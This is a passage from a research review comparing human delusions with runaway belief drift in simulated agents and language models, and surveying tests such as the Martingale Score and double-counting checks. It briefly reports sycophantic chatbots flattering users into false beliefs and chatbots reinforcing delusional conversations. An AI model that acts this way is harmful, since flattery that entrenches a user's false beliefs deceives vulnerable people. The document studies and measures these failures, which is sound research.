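| Human delusions | Relief from acting on the belief, or hostility that the person provokes | Avoidance, and too little weight on contrary evidence | Can last for years; growth unclear | People |
| Distrustful card player | A habit of distrust counts as evidence against the adviser | The agent underrates its feedback | Settled on a near-certain falsehood in up to 3.2% of agents | Simulation |
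| Slot-machine player | The agent counts its own plays as an expert's | Results count for less than plays | Ran away to a wrong machine in two of three runs | Simulation |
| Bacterium | A low estimate for running stops it from running | It collects no data on running | Stuck, but no worse | Simulation |
| Majority-vote training, many problems | The model's votes become its rewards | No true answers | Improved, then ran away to one answer for everything | Deployed kind |
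| Majority-vote training, 30 problems | The same | The same | Settled, with accuracy still high | Deployed kind |
| Search from a user's wrong guess | The guess shapes the queries | The model fails to find, open or use counter-evidence | Wrong answers; no repeated loop | Deployed kind |
| Agents' saved notes | Notes guide later actions and later notes | Notes omit their source, and agents stop checking | Errors persist; growth unproven | Deployed kind |
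| Sycophantic chatbot and naive user | Opinion shapes reply, and reply shapes opinion | The user takes flattery for impartial evidence | Ran away in up to half of conversations | Simulation |
| Recorded delusional chats | Each side's messages make delusional replies likelier | The chatbot sticks to its earlier replies | Persisted; cause uncertain | People and deployed kind |
| Conversations with a fixed goal | Earlier replies stay in the context | Little, since the goal does not change | Settled | Deployed kind |

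### Whether runaway drift needs both conditions

In every case where a belief ran away, the agent could generate support for it, and outside evidence did too little to correct it. This suggests that runaway drift needs both a feedback path and weak outside correction. The need for a feedback path is true by definition, because drift counts as runaway only if each step makes the next more likely. But a belief can go badly wrong without a feedback path. The agent that mistook soft tests for sharp ones became more than 99.9% sure of a falsehood after ten tests, and would have done so even if its belief had no effect on which test it ran.

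The other half needs rewording, since the amount of correction an agent needs depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose that in each round feedback adds a share g of the current error and outside evidence removes a share c:

new error = (1 + g − c) × old error

If g is 0.3, the error shrinks by a fifth each round when c is 0.5 but grows by a tenth when c is 0.2. In the slot-machine game that Ortega and colleagues simulated, the agent got outside evidence from every play, but it gave its own choice of machine more weight than the result, so even a loss made it more confident. The naive users that Chandra and colleagues simulated also kept receiving messages about the world, but they mistook flattery for impartial reports, so more messages often gave them more false support.

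The bacterium had a feedback path and no correction, yet its false estimate never moved. Its belief kept contrary evidence away, so c was zero, but it added no false evidence, so g was zero too. The same may be true of the man who stays indoors. If he also takes each quiet day as proof that hiding has kept him safe, his belief gains false support and can grow stronger.

*Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* describes a similar balance between two people. If they influence each other equally, and leaving out random noise, one version of its equation is

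rate of change of x = (K − 1.55E) × x − x³

K is how strongly the two people influence each other, and E is the weight they give to outside information. If K is 0.8 and E is 0.6, the bracket is negative and x shrinks to zero. If they become isolated and E falls to 0.4, the bracket is positive and x grows until the cubed term stops it. The model assumes that mutual influence and isolation both matter, so it can't confirm that they do. Oddly, x stands for the difference between the two people's beliefs, yet the simulation counts a large x as a shared delusion.

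Majority-vote training is the hardest case for the hypothesis, because accuracy can rise for hundreds of steps even though the model receives no true answers. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. Training on the other problems in the batch pushed the model towards the right answers about as strongly with majority votes as with true answers (0.075 and 0.074 on their scale), while each problem's own wrong label contributed only 0.007. The correction came from the model's answers to other problems, so a check doesn't have to come from outside the model.

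This kind of check fails when the errors share a direction. Wilson and colleagues proved that reversing a share ε of the rewards at random leaves the expected update pointing the same way but shrinks it to 1 − 2ε of its size. With 20% of the rewards reversed at random, the expected update should still be 60% of its full size. But a reward based only on answer length pushed the model away from the direction that true answers would have given.

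Other training methods also prevented collapse without using true answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority voting failed in three Qwen models, while a method that used rephrased questions as well as the originals stayed stable. Shafayat and colleagues made training more stable by fixing the labels in advance.

A better version of the hypothesis is that a belief runs away when the support it generates outweighs all the independent checks on it, from the world or from elsewhere in the agent. The simulated card player in Adams and colleagues' work fits this version, because it recovered from its errors unless a bad mood added to its habit of distrust. The search experiments can't test the hypothesis, because nothing carried over from one search to the next.

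### When a machine's state is evidence about people

Even if this rule fits every case, the process in a machine may differ from the process in a patient. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose three criteria for judging whether a machine's history has produced a state that corresponds to a particular human psychiatric process.

Under the cause criterion, the history must have changed the machine. Researchers can copy a trained machine exactly, so they can compare it with a copy that did not go through the same history. They also have to show a change in what the machine can do or tends to do, since a questionnaire score alone is not enough. Finally, they have to record whether the change lasts after a fresh start with nothing carried over.

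The alternatives criterion is whether anything other than a process shared with people could explain the change. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it was given accounts of traumatic events and fell after it was given a relaxation text. The model may have entered an anxious state, or it may have given the answers that usually follow such stories in its training text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies how a person's score would change, and all three predicted the direction and size of both effects. The experiment's results therefore fit both explanations.

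If the state comes from training, the recommended comparison is with a "told copy", a copy of the model from before that training that only reads the training examples or a description of the history. If the told copy behaves the same way as the trained model, researchers can't show that the training did more than a description would.

Results meet the correspondence criterion if they match one theory of the human process and not its rivals. In one set of experiments, dogs that had received inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. For decades, psychologists explained this by saying that the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. According to a rival theory, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and animals that can control the shock learn to suppress that response. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in these experiments.

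Researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. The default theory predicts this passivity, because silencing that area should keep the animal from learning to suppress it. The older theory does not, since these rats had no reason to learn that they were helpless.

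### The audit, and the cases here

Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies that describe a machine in psychiatric terms or produce a comparable state in one. The table shows how many studies received each rating. The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | – |
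| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | – |

No study of a machine trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to rule out imitation. Thirteen studies had data that supported another explanation. In 12 of them, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input alone reproduced at least part of the effect. Only three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive.

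Two language models coded the studies, and no human has checked their coding. The models agreed on the overall class of 41 studies but agreed less on the alternatives criterion. The set also includes a preprint by Schulz. The main finding probably still holds, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a study ran a forecast or a told copy.

None of the machine cases meets all three criteria either. The simulations do well on cause, because researchers can change one setting on its own. They also avoid the problem of imitation, since the agents were never trained on text. But nobody has used the bacterium to test one theory of delusion against another, and the card player was built to implement one theory. It can show that the theory's assumptions are enough to produce a stubborn false belief, but a match would be more convincing in a machine that nobody had built around the theory.

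Majority-vote training also allows a good comparison, because the same starting model kept improving when it trained on true answers. But nobody ran a told copy or tested a theory of delusion. The search experiments by Xiao and Yu had a good comparison too, but confirmation bias and trust in the user could explain their results equally well. The chat logs have no comparison copy, although replays that varied how much of a conversation a model received come closer to one.

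Machines can also provide evidence against a theory of people. If a machine implements a theory correctly but does not show the human symptom, the theory is incomplete. The standard account of delusions has this problem, because an agent that overrates all new evidence does not hold on to its beliefs.

Findings about people can suggest what to look for in a machine, but only an experiment on the machine can show whether it is there. For example, a language model that keeps its first answer might be giving too much weight to its earlier conclusions, as Baker's more severely deluded patients did, or it might keep the answer because its training rewarded consistency.

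### Why text about mental illness causes a problem

A language model's training text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts of illness, so the model can continue a paranoid opening convincingly even if no process inside it resembles paranoia. The bacterium has no description of a trapped bacterium to imitate, so its tumbling can come only from its estimates and experience.

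Two responses can look identical but have different sources. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people learned to fear a face in one of three ways. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

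The problem is greatest for conversations, especially when one model is asked to play a paranoid user. It is smaller for majority-vote training, where nothing in the input describes a delusion. Schulz's preprint shows how researchers can study something closer to a psychiatric theory without describing a delusion to the model. In each of 16 pairs, two identical small language models took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in every pair. The experiment had no told copy, so the result does not yet rule out imitation.

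### The argument from shared mathematics

The strongest argument for the comparison is that brains and language models may learn in the same general way. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models are atypical active inference agents. Training reduces the difference between the text a model predicts and the text it receives, much as perception reduces prediction error in active inference. A model's output also acts on the world, since people follow its advice, other software uses its text, and developers train later models on web pages that include some of its writing.

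In 2023 the main difference was that models had no fast way to perceive the effects of their actions. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and it learned little from what the previous one had done. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap by training models on their conversations with users, and perhaps by updating them continuously. Agents that act, observe the results and save notes have since narrowed the gap, so the comparison is stronger now than when Kulveit and colleagues proposed it.

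The way a model's output becomes part of its input has been compared to delusion of control, in which a person cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. The experiments on confidence fit this comparison less well, because Gemma treated its own answers differently from answers attributed to another model.

The mathematics matches more closely for circular inference, majority-vote training and an agent that repeatedly records the same event, all of which count old information as new evidence. In each case, a researcher can calculate how far the belief should have moved and compare that with how far it did. Shared mathematics is a reason to look for a common cause, but it does not establish one, because the same equation can describe systems that have little else in common. The equation for shared delusion, for example, is a general one for tipping points, and researchers have used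 similar models for divorce and for violence between partners.

### What the machines lack

Predictive processing theories explain delusions in terms of precision, which sets how much weight evidence gets. Most of the machine studies do not identify an equivalent. The card player built by Adams and colleagues has an explicit setting for precision, but none of the studies of language models described here found such a quantity inside the model.

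Researchers can estimate this weight from behaviour, but different faults can produce the same estimate. Schulz and Scheuber expect this ambiguity to limit tests of correspondence too, because an experimenter can silence a component only if it is separate enough from the rest of the model.

The experiments on language models also involved nothing like distress or social threat. Most delusions have strong emotional themes, such as persecution, love, jealousy or guilt, and Adams and colleagues cite evidence that anxiety helps cause persecutory beliefs. Emotions made delusions more common in their simulation, but "mood" there was only an expectation of high or low arousal.

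The content of the errors can differ even more. Rahman and colleagues give two examples from a Qwen model that had collapsed under majority-vote training, one about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases the model's reasoning reached the right result, but it gave 0 as its final answer. People with delusions, by contrast, often form elaborate beliefs about their own lives and find reasons to defend them. A model that becomes certain of a wrong answer to one problem is closer to a delusion, but it has nothing personal at stake.

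Even the card player matches only part of human delusion. Adams and colleagues say that a complete account must also explain why delusions resist the shared beliefs of other people, which normally keep a person's own beliefs in check. Their model also leaves out delusions that appear as a direct sense of meaning, with no understandable link to earlier feelings or events. They cite rates of 5–19% for such experiences among admissions for schizophrenia.

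### Useful theories and shared disorders

The claim that theories of delusion suggest useful experiments on machines is much easier to support than the claim that machines have the same disorder. Psychologists distinguish between avoiding contrary evidence and failing to use it, and the same distinction applies to the failures of search agents. Instructions that had helped people test their guesses also helped some models. These results would be useful even if the human and machine errors had entirely different causes.

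None of the evidence here shows a shared disorder. Schulz and Scheuber set aside the question of whether a machine can have a disorder, because the definition they use requires a dysfunction that harms the person who has it.

The distinction matters if researchers test treatments on machines. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a 2026 proposal by Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues to pilot psychological treatments on language models before testing them on people. If a model does not share the patients' process, its response only predicts how patients might respond, and researchers still have to check that prediction in human trials. In Wekenborg's data, a mindfulness text lowered models' ratings of emotions such as sadness and anxiety. It also more than halved the ratings of models in which the researchers had induced no emotion, so lower ratings do not show that the text relieved an emotional state.

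## How each mechanism could be detected

Different faults can lead to the same false belief. To tell the faults apart, an experimenter has to change one thing, such as how often a report appears or who picked the evidence, and compare the agent's response with that of a sound reasoner.

### The Martingale Score

The cheapest check needs only a record of the agent's beliefs. By the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict from a belief alone which way it will move next. He and colleagues built the Martingale Score on this. It is the slope M of a line fitted to many questions at once:

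change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, a pattern called entrenchment. For example, with an M of 0.1 and a constant of −0.05, a belief of 0.8 would rise to 0.83 on average, and one of 0.2 would fall to 0.17. If M is negative, beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as they would if the agent over-reacted to each new piece of evidence.

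To measure beliefs, He and colleagues had models reason step by step about yes-or-no questions. A judge, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability of "yes" at the start and after each step. The first probability is the prior, and the later ones provide the posterior. The published scores measure bias per step, so the bias can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments, and a conference's decisions to accept or reject papers. The table gives the scores for models that received no special instructions.

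| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these except GPT-4o's forecasting score differ significantly from zero. Telling models to question their own opinions made almost no difference on average, but having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment. Across all the instructions He and colleagues tried, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. The three negative scores came from paper reviews in which they told the model to argue only for what it already believed, which is odd because that instruction would be expected to increase entrenchment.

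In forecasting, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On their fitted line, a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponds to one above it. They did not find this link for paper reviews. The forecasting result is a correlation, so it can't prove that entrenchment caused the bad forecasts.

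The score may also partly measure the judge's beliefs. The prompt asked the judge for its own assessment as an independent observer, so one-sided reasoning may have contributed to a positive score by persuading the judge.

### What the score misses and what misleads it

An agent can have an M of zero and still be badly wrong. Suppose a program estimates how likely it is that thieves have robbed each of 50 warehouses. Its first estimates are between 5% and 15%. It inspects only the front shelves, which look the same whether or not thieves have emptied the back, so it correctly leaves its estimates unchanged and M is zero. If thieves have robbed half the warehouses, the estimates are far too low, but the program still passes the test, as would the diner who never tries the new restaurant.

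A Bayesian can reach the truth only if the prior allows for it and the evidence is rich enough to identify it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains the second condition. The Martingale Score tests neither. It also misses drift that is the same at every level of belief. If every belief rose by 0.05, the constant would be 0.05 and the slope would be zero.

A badly calibrated prior can cause the opposite mistake, in which a correct updater fails. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) proves that a Bayesian agent's beliefs are a martingale under its own expectations about the data. If those expectations are wrong, someone who knows the true frequencies can predict how the beliefs will change.

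An underconfident agent can get a high score even when it updates correctly. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. It then runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and applies Bayes' rule to the result. On average, its 60% beliefs rise to 67% and its 40% beliefs fall to 33%. The score is 0.7, about five times the highest in the table. Experimenters can guard against this by first checking the agent's priors on questions with known answers.

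Errors in measuring beliefs have the reverse effect, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* explains. If the judge reads one belief as too high, its next reading will probably be lower, which looks like over-reaction. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's errors have one of 0.1, a perfect reasoner would score −0.2. Predicting each change from the reading one step earlier corrects this, because that reading's error is unrelated to the errors in the change. On a simulated rational agent, this correction moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002.

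Even after the correction, five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, over-reacted to the results of chemistry and biology experiments they chose. The models in He et al. had mostly been reasoning without new data, so a model whose beliefs become more entrenched when it reasons on its own may well over-react when it receives new data.

### Too much weight on evidence

To test whether an agent over-weights evidence, an experimenter gives it evidence of known reliability and divides the change in its belief by the change Bayes' rule requires. A ratio above 1 indicates over-weighting. The experimenter needs the agent's probabilities before and after the evidence, preferably taken from the model's word probabilities.

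Using this method, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma over-reacted to opposing advice, with an average ratio of 2.58. If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall by 17 points to 63%. At Gemma's ratio, it would fall by 43 points to 37%. The ratio was only 1.10 for advice that agreed with Gemma, so the fault was specific to disagreement.

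An even simpler test is to give the model evidence that carries no information, such as advice from an adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions, and see whether it switches its answer. Gemma usually did if its confidence was below about 77%. A model may also switch just because it is asked twice, so this test needs a comparison with no advice, which Kumaran and colleagues included.

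A false alarm is likely if the experimenter and the agent make different assumptions about how fast the world changes. In the earlier example of two readings, the second reading should get twice as much weight in a changing world as in a stable one, so an experimenter who assumed a stable world would think an agent that reasonably expected change was over-reacting.

### Too much weight on priors

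Here the experimenter plants counter-evidence of known strength and looks for a change in belief that is too small, meaning a ratio below 1. But a small change is correct if a lot of evidence already supports the belief, so the experimenter also has to know how much there is.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this in nine open-weight models by estimating how many new observations a belief was worth. They described a coin's earlier tosses, added new ones, and compared how much each set influenced the model's prediction. If 75% of 64 earlier tosses were heads but only 25% of 16 new ones were, a Bayesian with no other information should predict about 65% heads. A model that gave the 64 earlier tosses the weight of only 9 new ones would predict 43%, and one that gave them the weight of 151 would predict 70%.

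Li and colleagues found these extremes when they summarized the 64 tosses, for example as "48 heads and 16 tails". When they listed every toss instead, models treated the same evidence as 20 to 53 tosses. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones, but when models first reasoned and wrote down the counts, the figure was between 58 and 67 in both formats. The wording of the question also mattered. When models were told the coin's rate directly, no amount of evidence changed their answer to one question, but with another question the stated rate had as much weight as 54 tosses. A prior that looks stubborn may therefore come from the format, so a careful test would use several formats.

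Planted evidence of unknown strength is harder to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning, claiming that its second choice of move was the correct one. The more confident the agent already was, the less the sentence affected it. An agent that followed Bayes' rule could show the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish that the agent was stubborn. Evidence that is three times as likely if the agent is wrong as if it is right should lower a belief of 60% to 33%, but a belief of 95% only to 86%.

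### Counting the same evidence again

If an agent receives an exact copy of a report it has already used, its confidence should stay the same. If its confidence rises, it has counted the report twice. This test requires only prompts and stated probabilities, so an outsider can run it on a commercial model.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, ran this test on recent models. Each model received six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. Depending on the case, a source's three reports were copies, had independent errors, or were partly related. The prompt explained how the reports were generated, so Shao and colleagues could calculate the exact posterior.

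Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct answer in every case. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. Starting from even odds, three copies from one source should raise a model's confidence to 65%, but that weight would raise it to 86%. GPT-6 Luna gave the evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so the difference may be due to that rather than to the models themselves.

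A rise in confidence after repeated reports is a false alarm if the reports contain new information. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when somewhat related and 1.3 when strongly related. Telling a model to count each source only once can therefore make it less accurate. When the errors were unrelated, Opus and Sol followed this instruction, and their typical error rose from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku more accurate on copied reports but less accurate on independent ones.

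Shao and colleagues told the models which reports shared a source, but an agent's saved notes often omit this. Researchers could adapt the test by duplicating one entry in an agent's notes, such as a record of a single timeout, and asking the agent how likely it is that the service has failed.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

In the box game, a self-deluded model opens a box at random and becomes certain that the prize is inside. To detect this, an experimenter chooses the action with a coin toss, records it in the agent's history as the agent's own, and asks the agent what it believes before any result arrives. The belief should not change, and if it shifts towards whatever would have made the action a good one, the agent is treating its own action as evidence. This test requires the experimenter to be able to edit the agent's history.

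A martingale test would miss self-delusion, because the false certainty averages out over many games. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) compares a language model's prediction for the next item with its average prediction for later ones. This test and the one in *From Drift to Coherence* can detect a systematic shift, but detecting self-delusion requires randomising the action.

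The likely false alarm is a model that is only keeping to a choice it has made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model had to choose one of ten options in secret. At first no choice existed, and the model's later answers were spread over all ten options. Once a randomly sampled choice appeared in its history, the model followed that choice about 99% of the time. This was correct, because choosing an option makes it the chosen one. The test question must therefore be about something the action can't affect, such as where the prize already was.

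So far, researchers have run the full comparison only on simulated agents, such as the slot-machine player. Kumaran and colleagues came close by showing or hiding a model's first answer, but the model usually had reason to give that answer. A cleaner version would use questions on which a model is evenly split and assign its "first answer" at random.

### Choosing what to see

If an agent keeps a false belief because of the evidence it chooses to see, the belief should weaken when someone else chooses the evidence. To test this, the experimenter needs a log of everything the agent saw and a way to give a copy of the agent different material.

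*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) tests how much an agent depends on whoever selects its documents. The audit changes which five documents an agent sees and measures the effect on its decisions. In open-weight models, this effect predicted the direction and size of their decisions after reading 45 other documents. Current versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resisted sustained steering much better, although short sets of documents could still affect them. The audit does not test whether an agent would choose a one-sided set for itself. Xiao and Yu recorded the agent's searches at each stage, but did not give the documents it had chosen to another copy of the agent.

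Researchers can also compare an agent's choices with a separate estimate of where uncertainty is highest. In the biochemical study, models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning records but kept choosing experiments similar to ones already in the prompt. When the researchers removed the list of past results and left only a statistical tool trained on them, the models' choices became about as exploratory as those of Thompson sampling. The added exploration did not reliably improve performance, so staying close to past experiments is not always a fault.

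Comparing learners on chosen and unchosen evidence can mislead, because people can do worse with someone else's evidence even when their own choices were not biased. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked 306 adults to work out which objects switched on a machine. One group ran their own tests, a second watched a recording of someone else's, and a third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. When the machine needed two particular objects at once, 69% of the first group identified both, compared with 45% of the second and 12% of the third. The study also included six language models, but only with tests the models chose themselves.

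### Twins with the same rewards

The recordings in that experiment make it a yoked design, in which two learners receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. The design comes from experiments in which dogs received shocks they could not escape, while each dog's partner could end the shock for both by pressing a panel. Two animals differ from the start, which weakens the comparison, but two copies of a model do not.

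In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of copies of a very small Qwen3 model on a game in which they pressed a button twice, choosing A or B each time. One copy in each pair usually received a reward if it pressed B and then A, and rarely otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards at the same times, whatever it pressed. Schulz then kept only the models' weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game.

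In all eight pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster than its twin, by 4 points on average. To find out whether having control helped or lacking it hurt, Schulz added copies that received no rewards in the first game. Control had helped, since the copies with it gained 3.8 points more than the no-reward copies, while their twins did about as well as the no-reward copies.

But control had also changed what the copies practised. Those with control pressed B and then A in almost every round, and their twins seldom did. Other copies, trained without rewards to imitate the copies with control, got 3.4 of the 3.8 points. Schulz's experiment with 16 pairs, described earlier, removed this difference by having both twins make the same presses. The twin whose rewards depended on its presses still learned a new task faster than the one whose rewards came at random, by 8.7 points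 on average. It is unclear whether this faster learning requires control itself or only training that keeps pushing in one direction. The models were tiny and the games were artificial.

Schulz varied who controlled the rewards, but the same design could isolate the effect of letting an agent choose its own data. Suppose three copies of a search agent start with the same wrong guess. The first chooses which documents to open, the second reads those same documents in the same order, and the third reads an equal number picked by a neutral procedure. If the chosen documents sustain the guess, the first two copies will keep it and the third will drop it. If the act of choosing sustains it, only the first copy will keep it.

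The second copy should only read, not propose tests, because the people who proposed tests but were shown the results of different ones did worst. Even then, it might do badly for reasons unrelated to bias. Schulz describes an earlier experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues in which a game-playing program failed to learn from the data that had taught an identical program. Repeating the comparison with a correct starting guess would show whether neutral documents are simply more informative. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a language model.

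### Labels a model gives itself

When a model trains on its own majority answers, developers can check for drift using a set of true answers that the training never uses. The warning sign is that the model's answers increasingly agree with each other while their accuracy on this set falls. This check requires both the true answers and access to the training run. Measures that don't need true answers, such as how often the majority answer changes, can only suggest where to check.

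A small held-out set can produce a false alarm by chance. Shafayat and colleagues held back only about 174 problems. If a model answers each one once and gets half right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a drop of a few points may be due to chance. Several attempts at each problem would reduce the noise. Developers also have to avoid using the set too often to choose settings, because it would then become part of the loop it is supposed to check.

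### Which tests researchers have run

| Mechanism | Test and sign of the fault | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any predictable drift | Martingale Score above or below zero | He and colleagues ran it on 2024–25 models; a corrected version exists for 2026 models |
| Over-weighted evidence | Belief changes more than Bayes' rule requires | Kumaran and colleagues ran it on Gemma 3 and GPT-4o |
| Over-weighted priors | Planted counter-evidence changes belief too little | Li and colleagues ran it on nine open-weight models; results depend on format |
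| Repeated counting | Exact copies raise confidence | Shao and colleagues ran it on recent models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol; proposed for agents' notes |
| Own action as evidence | Belief follows a randomly assigned action | Run on simulated agents; proposed for language models |
| Selective sampling | Belief weakens when someone else chooses the evidence | Partial tests on current agents; three-copy comparison proposed |
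| Self-labelling | Agreement rises while accuracy on outside answers falls | Run while training small models |
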